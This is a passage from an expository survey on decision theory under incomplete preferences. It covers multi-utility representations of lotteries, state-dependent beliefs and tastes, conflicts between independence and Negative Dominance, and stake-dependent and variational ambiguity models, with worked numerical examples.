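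If society only has to be indifferent whenever every individual is, its sum of utilities may give positive weight to one of a person's utilities and negative weight to another. McCarthy and colleagues drop continuity as well as completeness, and find that this indifference version of Harsanyi's theorem still holds almost unchanged if utilities can be lexicographic vectors.

### From a one-way utility to a set

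Aumann's 1962 theorem gave a single affine function for an incomplete order, with a higher value for x than for y whenever x ≻ y, and equal values whenever x ∼ y. The converses do not hold, because the function also ranks pairs that the person does not. For finitely many prizes, independence and Aumann's weak continuity condition guarantee that such a function exists.

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls it an Aumann utility and explains that it is useful mainly because someone who maximizes it never chooses a lottery when a better one is available. But it does not determine the original order. In the example, the utilities with middle values 0.3 and 0.5 are both Aumann utilities, and you cannot tell from either one that the middle prize and a 40% chance of the best prize are unranked.

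A multi-utility representation recovers the whole order, because x ≽ y holds exactly when x has at least as high an expected utility as y under every utility in the set. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, credits Aumann with a result of this kind, but Shapley and Baucells proved the first general theorem for lotteries in 1998. They showed that independence and mixture continuity are enough for such a representation if there are finitely many prizes. For infinitely many prizes, they also assumed that the set of favourable differences has an interior relative to the space it spans.

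Dubra and colleagues objected that no obvious assumption about preferences would justify this geometric condition. McCarthy and colleagues later found that the condition is equivalent to such an assumption, singleton domination, the axiom that one improvement weakly dominates all the others.

Dubra and colleagues avoided the condition by strengthening continuity. Their prizes form a compact metric space, such as all sums of money from £0 to £1 million. They require the order to be closed, which means that if xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n, and the lotteries xₙ and yₙ converge to x and y, then x ≽ y. If the order also satisfies independence, a set of continuous utilities represents it.

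For finitely many prizes, the proof uses only the set K of favourable differences. This set is a convex cone, and mixture continuity makes it closed. Suppose x is not at least as good as y, so d = x − y lies outside K. Let k be the point of K nearest to d, and treat the entries of n = k − d as utilities of the prizes. Under these utilities, a difference c changes expected utility by n·c, the sum of the products of corresponding entries.

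1. n·k = 0, since otherwise stretching or shrinking k would bring it closer to d.
2. n·c ≥ 0 for every c in K, since otherwise moving a little from k in the direction c would bring it closer to d without leaving K.
3. n·d = n·k − n·n, which is negative.

The differences c with n·c = 0 form a hyperplane that separates d from K. So the utility n respects every weak preference in the order but ranks y above x. Finding such a utility for every pair in which x is not at least as good as y gives a set of utilities that represents the order.

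In the example, the middle prize is not at least as good as an even chance of the best prize, and their difference is d = (−0.5, 1, −0.5). The favourable difference nearest to d is about 0.893 × (−0.8, 1, −0.2), in the direction from a 20% chance of the best prize to the middle prize. Subtracting d from it gives a multiple of (−2, −1, 3). Adding 2 to each entry of (−2, −1, 3) and dividing by 5 gives u₁ = (0, 0.2, 1).

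The set of utilities may have to be infinite. With three prizes, K lies in a plane and three utilities are always enough. With four prizes, K can be a round cone, which no finite set of utilities can represent, though a countable set can. If all the person's preferences follow from a finite list of comparisons, K has finitely many flat sides. It is then closed even without a continuity axiom, and finitely many utilities are enough. Aryal uses this fact for finite sets of options without lotteries.

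### What replaces the choice of unit and zero

Different sets of utilities can represent the same order. We can form a cone from any set by multiplying its members by nonnegative numbers, adding the results, adding constants and including all limits. Two sets represent the same order exactly when they produce the same cone. In the example, the cone contains every function au₁ + bu₂ + c with a and b nonnegative. Adding the utility with middle value 0.5 to the set, or replacing u₁ by 10u₁ + 3, leaves the cone and the order unchanged.

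The proof again uses separation, this time among utilities. Every function in the cone respects the order. If v lies outside the cone, a hyperplane separates v from the cone, which gives lotteries x and y with x ≽ y but v(x) < v(y). The cone is therefore the set of all affine functions that respect the order. For a complete order with utility u, the cone consists of the functions au + b with a ≥ 0 and b any real number, which is the usual uniqueness result with the constant functions included.

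One order contains another exactly when its cone lies inside the other's, because an order that ranks more pairs has fewer functions that respect all its rankings. If a second person is sure that the middle value lies between 0.4 and 0.5, their order contains the first person's, although both are incomplete. The containment lemma for complete orders is the case in which each cone has only one direction apart from the constants.

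Each utility in the set has its own unit, so the weights in a completion have no meaning by themselves. The utility with middle value 0.3 gives u₂ a weight of 1/6, but replacing u₂ with 10u₂ changes that weight to 1/60. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 does not depend on these units.

### Utilities that respect strict preference

Some utilities in a representing set may assign equal value to two options even when one is strictly preferred. The person in the example strictly prefers the middle prize to a 20% chance of the best, but u₁ gives both the same value. Someone who maximized u₁ could therefore choose the worse option. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno 2017) proves that, under the assumptions of Dubra and colleagues, there is always a representing set that consists entirely of Aumann utilities.

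In the example, it is enough to keep all the utilities with middle values strictly between 0.2 and 0.8, leaving out u₁ and u₂. If x is at least as good as y under all of these utilities, it is also at least as good under their limits, u₁ and u₂. More generally, if w is an Aumann utility, one can replace each u in the set with the utilities u + εw for all positive ε.

The new set is missing its end points, so it is not compact. Evren shows that no compact set of Aumann utilities can represent the order in this way unless the order is complete or has no strict preferences. If the set were compact, the strict preferences would be open and the weak order closed, and by Schmeidler's theorem an order with any strict preferences would be complete.

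The missing end points matter when the available lotteries form a disc inside the triangle of all lotteries over three prizes. Exactly one lottery in the disc maximizes u₁, and none of the others is better, since each has a lower value under u₁. But this lottery maximizes none of the utilities with middle values strictly between 0.2 and 0.8, so someone who looked for acceptable choices by maximizing those utilities would miss it. Aumann showed that this cannot happen if the available lotteries are all the mixtures of finitely many lotteries.

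Evren instead represents strict preference directly. In his theorem, x ≻ y holds exactly when x has a higher expected utility than y under every utility in a compact set, and x ∼ y holds exactly when their expected utilities are equal under every utility in the set. Evren assumes that strict preference is open and that both strict preference and indifference satisfy independence. He also assumes that a lottery is indifferent to y if it is a limit of lotteries better than y and also a limit of lotteries worse than y. If the set of utilities is convex, the acceptable choices from any convex menu are exactly the lotteries that maximize expected utility for at least one utility in the set.

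Under this rule, the person would not prefer the middle prize to a 20% chance of the best, even though the middle prize is better under u₂ and no worse under u₁. Evren acknowledges this as a normative disadvantage but considers it reasonable to accept for the sake of a useful analytical tool. That seems fair for predicting choices, but it is a poor reason to tell someone that an improvement by one of their own standards, with no loss by the other, doesn't count.

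The method can also miss options a person might choose when the menu is not convex. Suppose a person's two utilities assign 10 and 0 to a legal career, 0 and 10 to a musical career, and 4 and 4 to a third career. The three are unranked against each other, so the person might choose the third. But the third does not maximize any weighted average of the utilities, because every such average gives it 4 and gives at least one of the others 5 or more. A coin toss between the legal and musical careers would be better than the third career under both utilities, but the menu doesn't include it.

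### When there are too many prizes

McCarthy and colleagues prove that independence and mixture continuity guarantee a multi-utility representation if the space of lotteries has countable dimension. This covers lotteries with finitely many possible results when the prizes are finite or countable in number, such as whole numbers of pence. Uncountably many prizes give a space of uncountable dimension, and in every such space some order satisfies both axioms but has no multi-utility representation.

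Their counterexample adapts a construction by Victor Klee from 1953. In terms of lotteries, suppose the prizes are nothing, a car, and one token for each real number between 0 and 1. For any n different tokens, there is a lottery that gives the car with chance n/(n+1) and otherwise one of those n tokens, all equally likely. A person considers every such lottery at least as good as nothing. They also accept whatever follows from these comparisons by independence and transitivity, but make no other comparisons.

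This person does not consider getting the car for certain at least as good as getting nothing, because every favourable difference measured from nothing involves some chance of a token. The order is also mixture continuous, because any line of mixtures involves only finitely many tokens, and only finitely many of the original comparisons involve no other tokens. Within that part of the space, the favourable differences therefore form a cone with flat sides, which is closed.

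Suppose now that an affine utility respects the order and assigns 0 to nothing and −1 to the car. An even chance of the car or any given token must be worth at least 0, so each token is worth at least 1. Since there are uncountably many tokens, there is some whole number k such that infinitely many of them are worth at most k. Choose n of these, with n greater than k. The lottery that combines them with the car is worth at most (k − n)/(n + 1), which is negative. This is a contradiction, because the person considers the lottery at least as good as nothing. So every affine utility that respects the order assigns the car at least as high a value as nothing. Any set of such utilities would therefore rank the car against nothing, although the person leaves the two unranked.

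With countably many tokens, the argument fails. If the j-th token has value 2j − 1, any n tokens are worth at least n² in total, because the first n odd numbers add up to n², so they average at least n. The lottery with those tokens is then worth at least (−n + n)/(n + 1) = 0. This utility therefore respects the order but ranks the car below nothing.

One stronger continuity axiom guarantees a multi-utility representation if the set of prizes is finite or countable, but for every uncountable set there is a counterexample. Leonetti (2022) shows this in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*. The axiom requires the order to be closed under limits of sequences, where a sequence of lotteries converges only if its expected utility converges for every utility function, including discontinuous ones. The result answered a question that Dubra and colleagues had left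 open about lotteries with finitely many possible results.

Their own theorem still holds for uncountable sets of prizes because they measure closeness with continuous utilities only. A sure payment slightly below £100 then counts as close to a sure £100, so their axiom excludes someone who needs exactly £100 for a ticket and has no use for any smaller sum. For this person, receiving nothing is at least as good as receiving £99.99 or any other sum below £100, but not at least as good as receiving £100.

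McCarthy and colleagues asked in 2021 whether it is enough for the order to be closed under all limits, not only limits of sequences, when closeness takes every affine utility into account. They had shown that a weaker requirement is not enough, namely that the options at least as good as any given option form a closed set, and so do those at most as good. Leonetti raised the question again in 2022 for lotteries with finitely many possible results, and no answer seems to have appeared since. One difficulty is that the differences between lotteries can converge even when the lotteries themselves do not. Leonetti shows that this can't happen for sequences once what the two lotteries have in common is removed, but the argument doesn't extend to more general limits.

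McCarthy and colleagues prove that adding countable domination to independence and mixture continuity guarantees a multi-utility representation. Their proof starts with the countable list of improvements that dominate all others. Together with any unfavourable difference, this list spans a space of countable dimension, so the difference can be separated from the favourable ones in that space. A theorem by Leonid Kantorovich then extends the resulting utility to the other lotteries without reversing any preference.

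The axiom allows spaces of any dimension. For example, someone might consider one option at least as good as another only if the extra money it offers at least equals the distance between them in all other respects. Extra money then dominates every improvement, however many other respects there are.

Countable domination is not necessary, however. Suppose each option has an infinite sequence of scores, and one option is at least as good as another when every score is at least as high. The scores are then the utilities. Any countable list of improvements stays countable when every whole-number multiple of each improvement is added. For this longer list, there is an improvement whose k-th score is 1 higher than the k-th score of the k-th entry. No multiple of an improvement on the original list is at least as good as this new one, so no countable list dominates everything.

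Leonetti also proves a theorem for any number of prizes under an even stronger form of continuity, but each utility can be nonzero at only countably many prizes. With a continuum of prizes, each utility would treat almost all of them as equally good. For most applications, it is simpler to work with countably many prizes or to accept the continuous utilities of Dubra and colleagues.

### When beliefs and tastes are both incomplete

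A person comparing acts may be unsure both how likely the states are and how good the prizes are. A natural representation uses a set of pairs, each with a probability p and a utility u, and ranks act f at least as high as act g if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every pair. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane gave axioms for such sets in 1995, starting from strict preference. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006) gives a simpler treatment that starts from weak preference and assumes finitely many states and prizes.

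Independence and closedness alone guarantee only a set of functions v, obtained from separating hyperplanes. Each v assigns a number v(s, c) to getting prize c in state s, and an act's value is the sum of these numbers, weighted by the chances of the prizes in each state. A function v corresponds to a pair of a probability p and a utility u only if v(s, c) = p(s)u(c). Otherwise, the utility of a prize varies with the state.

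Such functions appear even when the order comes from pairs. In an example by Seidenfeld and colleagues, a person uses two pairs to compare acts over two states. The utility in each pair assigns 0 to the worst prize and 1 to the best.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of middle prize in state 1 | Utility of middle prize in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second pair | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
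| Average of the two functions v | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.231 |

If one act is at least as good as another under both pairs, it is also at least as good under their average. So the average gives a completion that satisfies independence and continuity, but not monotonicity. Under the average, the middle prize for sure is worth 0.25, so it ranks below a 30% chance of the best prize. But if the person gets the worst prize in state 2 either way, getting the middle prize in state 1 is worth 0.065, while getting a 30% chance of the best prize in state 1 is worth only 0.06.

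Every other weighted average of the two pairs has the same problem, so a monotone expected-utility completion must use one of the two pairs. This is much less flexible than the result for lotteries, which allowed any value between two utilities. It also explains why Harsanyi's theorem does not carry over easily to acts. Danan and colleagues recall that aggregation is impossible in general when people with subjective expected utilities have different beliefs.

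Anscombe and Aumann's theory for complete orders includes a state-independence axiom to exclude utilities that vary with the state. Nau's version applies when one constant lottery is at least as good as another given an event whose probability the person considers to be above some positive number. The first lottery must then be at least as good as the second given any other event. For complete orders, the axiom leaves exactly one pair of a probability and a utility. A person with incomplete preferences may rank too few constant lotteries for the axiom to have much effect, so it guarantees only that at least one such pair respects the preferences.

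Nau gives an example with three states, each with a probability of at least 0.1. Act f yields the worst prize in state 1, the middle prize in state 2 and the best prize in state 3, and the person considers it at least as good as a sure 0.5. They also consider its advantage over the sure 0.5 large enough to make up for either of two changes:

- getting the middle prize instead of a 90% chance of the best in state 1
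- getting a 10% chance of the best instead of the middle prize in state 2.

If the middle prize has the same utility m in every state, these changes lower expected utility by p₁(0.9 − m) and p₂(m − 0.1). At least one of these amounts is positive, so f must be worth more than 0.5. Its lowest possible value is about 0.564, when the states have probabilities 0.41, 0.1 and 0.49 and m is about 0.743. If the middle prize can instead have utility 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, neither change lowers expected utility. With the same probabilities, f is then worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.49 = 0.5. The ordinary state-independence axiom does not exclude this case.

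Nau therefore proposes strong state-independence. If the advantage of one act over another is large enough to make up for replacing one constant lottery by another in event E, the axiom requires it to make up for the same replacement, scaled down by p/q, in any event F, where p is the lowest probability of E that the person's preferences allow and q is the highest probability of F. In the example, applying the axiom once raises the lower limit on f's value from 0.5 to 0.54, and repeated applications bring it towards 0.564. Given independence, closedness, and a best and a worst prize, the axiom holds exactly when the representing set consists of probability-utility pairs and their weighted averages. The averages never overturn a comparison on which all the pairs agree.

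Strong state-independence is too complicated to be as obvious as monotonicity. Its best defence is that it never excludes a probability-utility pair that already fits the person's preferences, so anyone who accepts such pairs as the right model should accept the comparisons it adds. Seidenfeld suggested a shortcut, in which a person must prefer f to g whenever weakly preferring g to f would violate the axioms. In Nau's example, this gives the limit of 0.564 immediately. But someone who finds incompleteness reasonable may not accept that ruling out one preference is a reason to hold the reverse.

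The same gap appears in a quantum version of the theory. In *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026), an act assigns a possible measurement result, with its quantum probabilities, to each state of the world. Requiring the order to be state-independent does not make each utility state-independent, so Duarte imposes a stronger condition directly on the utilities.

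Even a set of genuine pairs does not fully separate beliefs from tastes. Nau points out that if we halve a state's probability and double the unit of utility in that state, every v(s, c) stays the same. The probabilities therefore depend on the convention that the best and worst prizes are equally far apart in utility in every state.

In 2012, Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella identified a partial completeness axiom under which a person can be undecided about beliefs or about tastes, but not both. If only beliefs are incomplete, the person has a single utility, which a completion can share. If only tastes are incomplete, the person has one probability and a set of utilities.

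## Weakening or rejecting independence for incomplete preferences

The multi-utility representations in the previous section all assume full independence. Gilboa and colleagues defend the axiom without relying on completeness, arguing that a justification for preferring x to y should still hold when the same z is mixed into both.

The argument is less secure in the other direction. Independence also requires a person who ranks the mixtures to rank x and y, even if the mixtures contain only a tiny chance of either. Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017) add in *Incomplete Variational Preferences* that standard arguments for independence, such as Savage's sure-thing principle, assume that people can rank all possible options, not only the ones open to them. Anyone who rejects completeness denies this assumption.

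The hedging objection from Ellsberg's urns depends on unknown chances. A newer objection applies even when the person knows every chance, but only if their preferences are incomplete.

### Negative dominance

The person in the earlier example ranks one job at least as high as another only if it offers at least as much pay and at least as much leave. On the same scale, job (1, 1) pays 60,000 with 30 days of leave, (3, 0) pays 80,000 with 25 days, and (0, 3) pays 50,000 with 40 days. A coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3) has average scores of (1.5, 1.5), so it beats a sure (1, 1) under the unanimity rule. Yet the person prefers neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) to (1, 1), since the first has less leave and the second has less pay.

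Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds this preference implausible because the person will end up with one of the two jobs, never their average. The preference violates Negative Dominance, the principle that a person may strictly prefer lottery f to lottery g only if they strictly prefer some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g.

Nobody disputes the principle for complete preferences. If no outcome of f is better than any outcome of g, completeness implies that every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f, so g should be at least as good as f.

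One might blame the conflict on averaging, since a person need not care about average pay and average leave. Lederman's main theorem therefore assumes much less about averages. It shows that these five conditions are inconsistent:

1. A job with at least as much pay and at least as much leave is at least as good.
2. No other job is at least as good.
3. If the possible jobs in a lottery differ in only one respect, the lottery is exactly as good as a job with the average score in that respect.
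4. Preferences satisfy independence.
5. Preferences satisfy Negative Dominance.

The proof returns to the coin toss above. By condition 3, the job (1, 1) is exactly as good as an even chance of (−1, 1) or (3, 1), and as an even chance of (1, −1) or (1, 3). By independence, it is also exactly as good as a lottery with a one-quarter chance of each of these four jobs. If we replace (−1, 1) with the better job (−1, 3), and (1, −1) with the better job (3, −1), the new lottery is better than (1, 1), again by independence.

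The new lottery gives (3, 1) and (3, −1) with equal chances. These jobs differ only in leave, so by conditions 3 and 4 we can replace both with (3, 0). In the same way, we can replace (1, 3) and (−1, 3) with (0, 3). The result is an even chance of (3, 0) or (0, 3). This lottery is therefore better than (1, 1), although neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) is better than (1, 1) by itself.

The theorem does not depend on the risk neutrality that Condition 3 assumes. Lederman proves a version for people who are risk-averse within each dimension. It requires, for example, that a lottery over jobs differing only in pay be exactly as good as some job between its best and worst, and that any job between two such jobs be exactly as good as some gamble between those two.

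Condition 2 is also stronger than necessary, because the proof can work even if the person accepts some trade-offs. Suppose one utility counts a point of pay three times as much as a point of leave, and the other does the reverse. Then (1, 1) has utilities of 4 and 4, (3, 0) has 9 and 3, and (0, 3) has 3 and 9. Both (3, 0) and (0, 3) are still unranked against (1, 1), so the proof works as before. If the factor is two, both are at least as good as (1, 1), and the proof needs different jobs. Lederman's general proof assumes that suitable jobs can always be found, but with four lotteries of this form they exist only if one rate of exchange is more than four times the other. The conclusion still holds for closer rates, but the proof needs extra steps that improve very distant jobs with small probabilities.

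### Which principle to give up

A defender of independence can reject Negative Dominance and represent the person by a set of utilities, one for each standard the person accepts. Given condition 3, every utility in the example must then be a weighted sum of pay and leave. The coin toss is therefore better than (1, 1) under all of them, even though whichever job results will be worse than (1, 1) under at least one.

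This reply seems strong. Much of Negative Dominance's appeal comes from cases where preferences are complete, so that "not better" means "at most as good" and counts against an option. When two jobs are unranked, "not better" may only mean that the person has no view, which is not a reason to refuse the toss. The reply is less convincing if the person has no settled standards at all, because the set of utilities then describes their indecision without giving them reasons.

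Someone who drops condition 3 can keep both principles. Lederman's example uses the set of all utilities that never fall when pay or leave rises. One of these assigns 1 to jobs with at least 60,000 and at least 30 days, and 0 to all others. On this utility, (1, 1) has value 1 and the coin toss has value 0, so the person no longer prefers the toss. But this person can compare very few gambles. With leave fixed, they cannot rank an even chance of 50,000 or 90,000 against a sure 60,000, because the gamble has higher expected utility than the sure salary on some utilities in the set and lower on others. Lederman accepts that a rational person may violate condition 3, but argues that a rational person may also satisfy it and would then have to choose between the principles.

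Lederman explores a theory that gives up independence instead. In this theory, a lottery is exactly as good as its average if all its outcomes are ranked against each other. An even chance of (0, 0) or (3, 3) is therefore as good as (1.5, 1.5), but an even chance of (3, 0) or (0, 3) is not. The theory is consistent with Negative Dominance and with preferring stochastically dominant lotteries. It also keeps independence for any three lotteries whose outcomes are all ranked against each other.

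This approach has serious drawbacks. The lottery over four jobs at the start of the proof is no longer as good as (1, 1), although it is a coin toss between two lotteries that are each as good as (1, 1). A taste for security could explain Allais's violations of independence, but it does not explain this violation, which Lederman acknowledges needs a new justification. Lederman also found no simple utility representation for the theory, so for now it has no replacement for a set of affine utilities.

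### Opaque sweetening

In 2010 Caspar Hare described a related conflict, which philosophers call opaque sweetening. Raz's two careers can illustrate it. A person cannot rank the legal career and the musical career, and a small bonus would not change that. A coin toss has decided which of two envelopes contains the legal contract and which contains the musical one. Someone then adds the small bonus to the contract in the left envelope.

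Whether the left envelope contains the legal contract or the musical one, the person does not prefer it to the other contract, which is in the right envelope. So they know that, however the coin landed, they do not prefer what is in the left envelope. But the left envelope offers an even chance of each career with a bonus, while the right one offers the same chances without the bonus.

Lederman describes this as a conflict between a statewise form of Negative Dominance and a version of stochastic dominance for acts, which Ralf Bader discussed in 2018. Under the statewise form, one act can be preferred to another only if its outcome is better in at least one state. Negative Dominance itself permits choosing the left envelope, because it compares outcomes even when they occur in different states, and the legal career with a bonus is better than the legal career without one. Independence requires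 choosing the left envelope, since it allows us to improve each career in turn. The case for this choice is strong, because swapping the right envelope's contents between heads and tails doesn't change its chance of containing each career, and after the swap the left envelope is better in both states.

Stochastic dominance needs a careful definition when outcomes are unranked. Under the usual definition, f dominates g if, for every outcome, f is at least as likely as g to give something at least as good and, for some outcome, more likely. Suppose f gives the job (2, 2) with a 70% chance and (0, 0) otherwise, while g gives (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) with equal chances. Then f dominates g, although it has a 30% chance of a job worse than any that g can give. Lederman, who credits this problem to Russell, therefore requires that both lotteries can be divided into equally likely pieces and matched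 so that f's piece is never worse than its partner and is sometimes better. The left envelope meets this requirement.

### Incomplete models that keep part of independence

Negative Dominance is a problem only when tastes are incomplete. If one affine utility ranks all lotteries, one lottery can be better than another only if some outcome of the first has higher utility than some outcome of the second. The four models in the table assume such a utility and weaken independence because of how people treat uncertainty about the states.

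| Model | How f must compare with g | Independence kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-averse | f's lowest expected utility is at least as high as g's, for every set in a collection of sets of probabilities | Certainty independence |
| Twofold | f's lowest expected utility exceeds g's highest | Certainty independence |
| Confidence-based | f's expected utility is at least as high under every probability in a set that grows with the stakes | Mixing never reverses a ranking, but may remove or create one |
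| Variational | f's expected utility falls short of g's by no more than a fixed allowance for each probability | Mixing two ranked pairs in the same proportion preserves the ranking |

In all four models, utility on constant acts is affine and unique up to a positive affine transformation. This is because preferences over constant acts are complete in each model, and each version of independence, combined with the other axioms, is strong enough on those acts for the standard theorems to apply.

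### Several cautious selves

In *A Class of Incomplete and Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Nascimento and Riella (2008) describe a person as a group of selves who share a utility function. Each self follows the maxmin rule with its own set of probability measures, and the person ranks f at least as high as g when every self does. The order is complete if there is only one self, and the model reduces to the unanimity rule if each self has only one probability measure.

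To derive this representation, Nascimento and Riella consider lotteries whose prizes are acts and assume full independence for these lotteries. They also assume that mixing a constant act x into f state by state is exactly as good as tossing a coin between f and x before the state is known. Together, these assumptions imply certainty independence for acts. If f is at least as good as g, the first assumption implies that a coin toss between f and x is at least as good as one between g and x, and the second allows each coin toss to be replaced with the corresponding state-by-state mixture. A further axiom states that a mixture of any two acts is at least as good as the corresponding coin toss between them, because the mixture can hedge.

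Their example is an urn with 200 balls in four colours. Fifty balls are of the third colour, 50 are of the fourth, and the other 100 are of the first or second in unknown proportions. Both selves consider it possible that all four colours are equally likely. The first self also considers it possible that there are no balls of the first colour, and the second self also considers it possible that there are none of the second.

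| Bet | First self | Second self |
|---|---|---|
| First colour | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second colour | 0.25 | 0 |
| Third colour | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First or second colour | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The person prefers betting on the third colour to betting on the first, and cannot rank the first against the second. Mixing each of the bets on the third and first colours evenly with a bet on the second colour reverses the preference, which full independence forbids. The mixture with the first colour wins with a chance of exactly 0.25, however many balls there are of each colour. The mixture with the third colour is worth 0.25 to the first self but only 0.125 to the second.

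Utility is unique up to unit and zero, but different collections of sets of probabilities can represent the same order, just as different sets of utilities can. Nascimento and Riella also prove that such a person is at least as averse to ambiguity as some expected-utility maximizer exactly when all the selves' sets have a probability in common. In the example, they share the probability that makes the four colours equally likely. In a more general version, each self follows a variational rule, and changing the unit of utility rescales all the penalties.

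### The worst case against the best case

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, use a much more demanding test. A person strictly prefers f to g only if the lowest expected utility of f over a set C is higher than the highest expected utility of g over a set D. The sets must overlap and may be the same. The preference order determines both sets uniquely.

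Let both sets contain the probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first state. A sure 0.75 is then better than the bet (1, 0), whose highest expected utility is 0.7. Mixing each option equally with (1, 0) leaves the bet unchanged and turns the sure amount into (0.875, 0.375), whose lowest expected utility is 0.525. Since 0.525 is below 0.7, the person no longer ranks the two. Mixing in a constant act could not have this effect, because it shrinks and shifts the two expected utilities being compared equally.

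This order also violates monotonicity. The act (1, 0.1) is better than (0.9, 0) in both states, but its expected utility ranges from 0.37 to 0.73, and that of (0.9, 0) ranges from 0.27 to 0.63. The ranges overlap, so the acts are unranked. This follows from the model's central axiom, under which two acts are unranked against each other if some constant act, such as a sure 0.5 here, is unranked against both.

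Echenique and colleagues intend the model for people who know the range of results an act may have but do not compare acts state by state. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid. Someone who imagines low rival bids when considering an aggressive bid, and high ones when considering an honest bid, will not see that honest bidding is never worse. The model describes such mistakes well, but because it allows violations of monotonicity, it is a poor account of preferences that a person can justify. A twofold order that satisfies ordinary monotonicity reduces to expected utility with a single probability.

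When the sets C and D are equal, the twofold rule and Bewley's strict unanimity rule agree on every comparison with a constant act. Echenique and colleagues use this agreement to show that Gilboa and colleagues' derivation of the maxmin rule can start from a twofold order instead. The completion still uses the same utility.

### Preferences that depend on the stakes

*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) gives an example in which an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone has seen 15 draws with replacement, nine of them black. Bet f wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white. Bet g wins $1.5 million on black and loses $1 million on white. For simplicity, utility equals money.

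Each bet is better than not betting if the chance of black is above 40%. The draws are enough to reject a chance of 40% at the 10% significance level, but not at stricter levels. It seems reasonable to accept f on this evidence and to have no preference between g and not betting. Yet f is a mixture of g, with weight 1/100,000, and not betting, so full independence requires the person to treat both bets alike. Even certainty independence requires this, because not betting is a constant act.

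Hill observes that independence combines two requirements. Anyone who ranks f against no bet must also rank g against no bet, and the two rankings must go in the same direction. The example counts only against the first. Hill's axiom of Pure Independence therefore keeps only the second, which applies whenever the person ranks both pairs. All constant acts are ranked against one another, so among them Pure Independence is the same as full independence.

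In the representation, the person has a nested family of sets of probabilities. The stakes of a choice determine which set applies, and the person uses the unanimity rule with that set. Suppose that the chance of black lies between 0.45 and 0.7 for small bets, and between 0.3 and 0.85 for bets of a million dollars. The expected gain from f is at least 25 × 0.45 − 10 = $1.25, so the person accepts it. The expected gain from g ranges from −$250,000 to $1.125 million, so the person leaves it unranked.

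Different measures of the stakes give different versions of the model, one of which uses the largest difference in utility between the two acts in any state. Only the order of the stakes matters, so changing the unit or zero of utility does not affect preferences. The family of sets is unique.

Hill has to weaken transitivity too. Suppose the person holds some copies of f and can add one more. If the stakes depend only on the difference between the two acts, each addition is a small decision, and the person accepts it. After 100,000 steps they hold g, which they would not have accepted in a single step. Hill points out that the model never produces a cycle, because transitivity fails only by leaving pairs unranked. But someone who receives the offers one at a time still ends up with a bet that their evidence does not support. Chambers and colleagues think transitivity is more appealing when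 preferences are incomplete, since people can then avoid the difficult comparisons that could lead to a contradiction. The sequence of small bets is a problem for that view because every comparison in it is easy.

Hill distinguishes two ways of completing the order when the person has to choose. A cautious government might use only the beliefs it holds with enough confidence for the stakes. An entrepreneur might act on every belief, including hunches.

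### Advisers with different weights

The unanimity rule gives every probability a veto. Faro (2014), in *Variational Bewley Preferences*, describes a central banker whose most trusted advisers expect a large gain from a new policy, while a less trusted one expects a tiny loss. Under the unanimity rule, the tiny loss is enough to prevent the change. Faro instead gives each probability p an allowance c(p), which is the largest expected loss under p that the person will accept. The person ranks f at least as high as g when, for every p,

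expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p.

At least one probability has an allowance of zero, and a probability with an infinite allowance never matters. The allowances are amounts of utility, so replacing u by au + b multiplies each of them by a. For a given u, they are unique if utility has no upper or lower limit.

Dominance Independence replaces the independence axiom. If f is at least as good as g, and h is at least as good as k, then αf + (1−α)h must be at least as good as αg + (1−α)k. Setting h equal to k shows that mixing f and g with the same h, in the same proportions, preserves their ranking. The converse can fail, so f's mixture can be at least as good as g's even when f is not at least as good as g.

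Suppose the penalties from the rule V serve as allowances, 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.1 at p = 0.2. The bet (1, 0) is not at least as good as a sure 0.4, because at p = 0.2 it is worth 0.2 less, which exceeds the allowance. Mixing both evenly with a sure 0 changes the bet to (0.5, 0) and the sure amount to 0.2. The shortfall at p = 0.2 is then 0.1, equal to the allowance, so the first mixture is at least as good as the second, although the person does not rank the original acts.

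The same numbers show why transitivity fails. The act (0.7, 0.2) is halfway between the bet and the sure 0.4. The bet is at least as good as this act, and this act is at least as good as the sure 0.4, because each comparison has a shortfall of 0.1 at p = 0.2, which is within the allowance. But the bet is not at least as good as the sure 0.4, because the shortfall between them is 0.2, which exceeds the allowance.

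Faro proves that adding either transitivity or full independence reduces the model to the unanimity rule. In this model, full independence implies transitivity. Suppose f is at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h. By Dominance Independence, ½f + ½g is at least as good as ½g + ½h. Both mixtures contain g with weight one half, so full independence lets us remove it, leaving f at least as good as h. Conversely, transitivity implies full independence by an argument like the one for Shapley and Baucells's axioms. Adding completeness restricts the model further, to expected utility with a single probability.

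Unlike Hill's model, Faro's allows strict cycles. In Faro's example, five horses run in a race, and the person trusts only the prediction that the fifth will win. The allowance for any other prediction is 10 times the probability it assigns to one of the other four winning.

| Act | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 | Horse 3 | Horse 4 | Horse 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| f₂ | 90 | 80 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
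| f₃ | 80 | 70 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| f₄ | 70 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 100 |

Moving from f₁ to f₂ loses 10 if any of the first three horses wins, which is within the allowance, and gains 30 if the fourth wins. Moving back would lose 30 if the fourth wins, which exceeds the allowance. So the person strictly prefers f₂ to f₁, and for the same reason f₃ to f₂, f₄ to f₃ and f₁ to f₄. Faro interprets such cycles as a drawback of listening to less trusted advisers when the most trusted ones see no difference. That drawback seems acceptable for a committee, but a person could hardly defend all four preferences to someone else.

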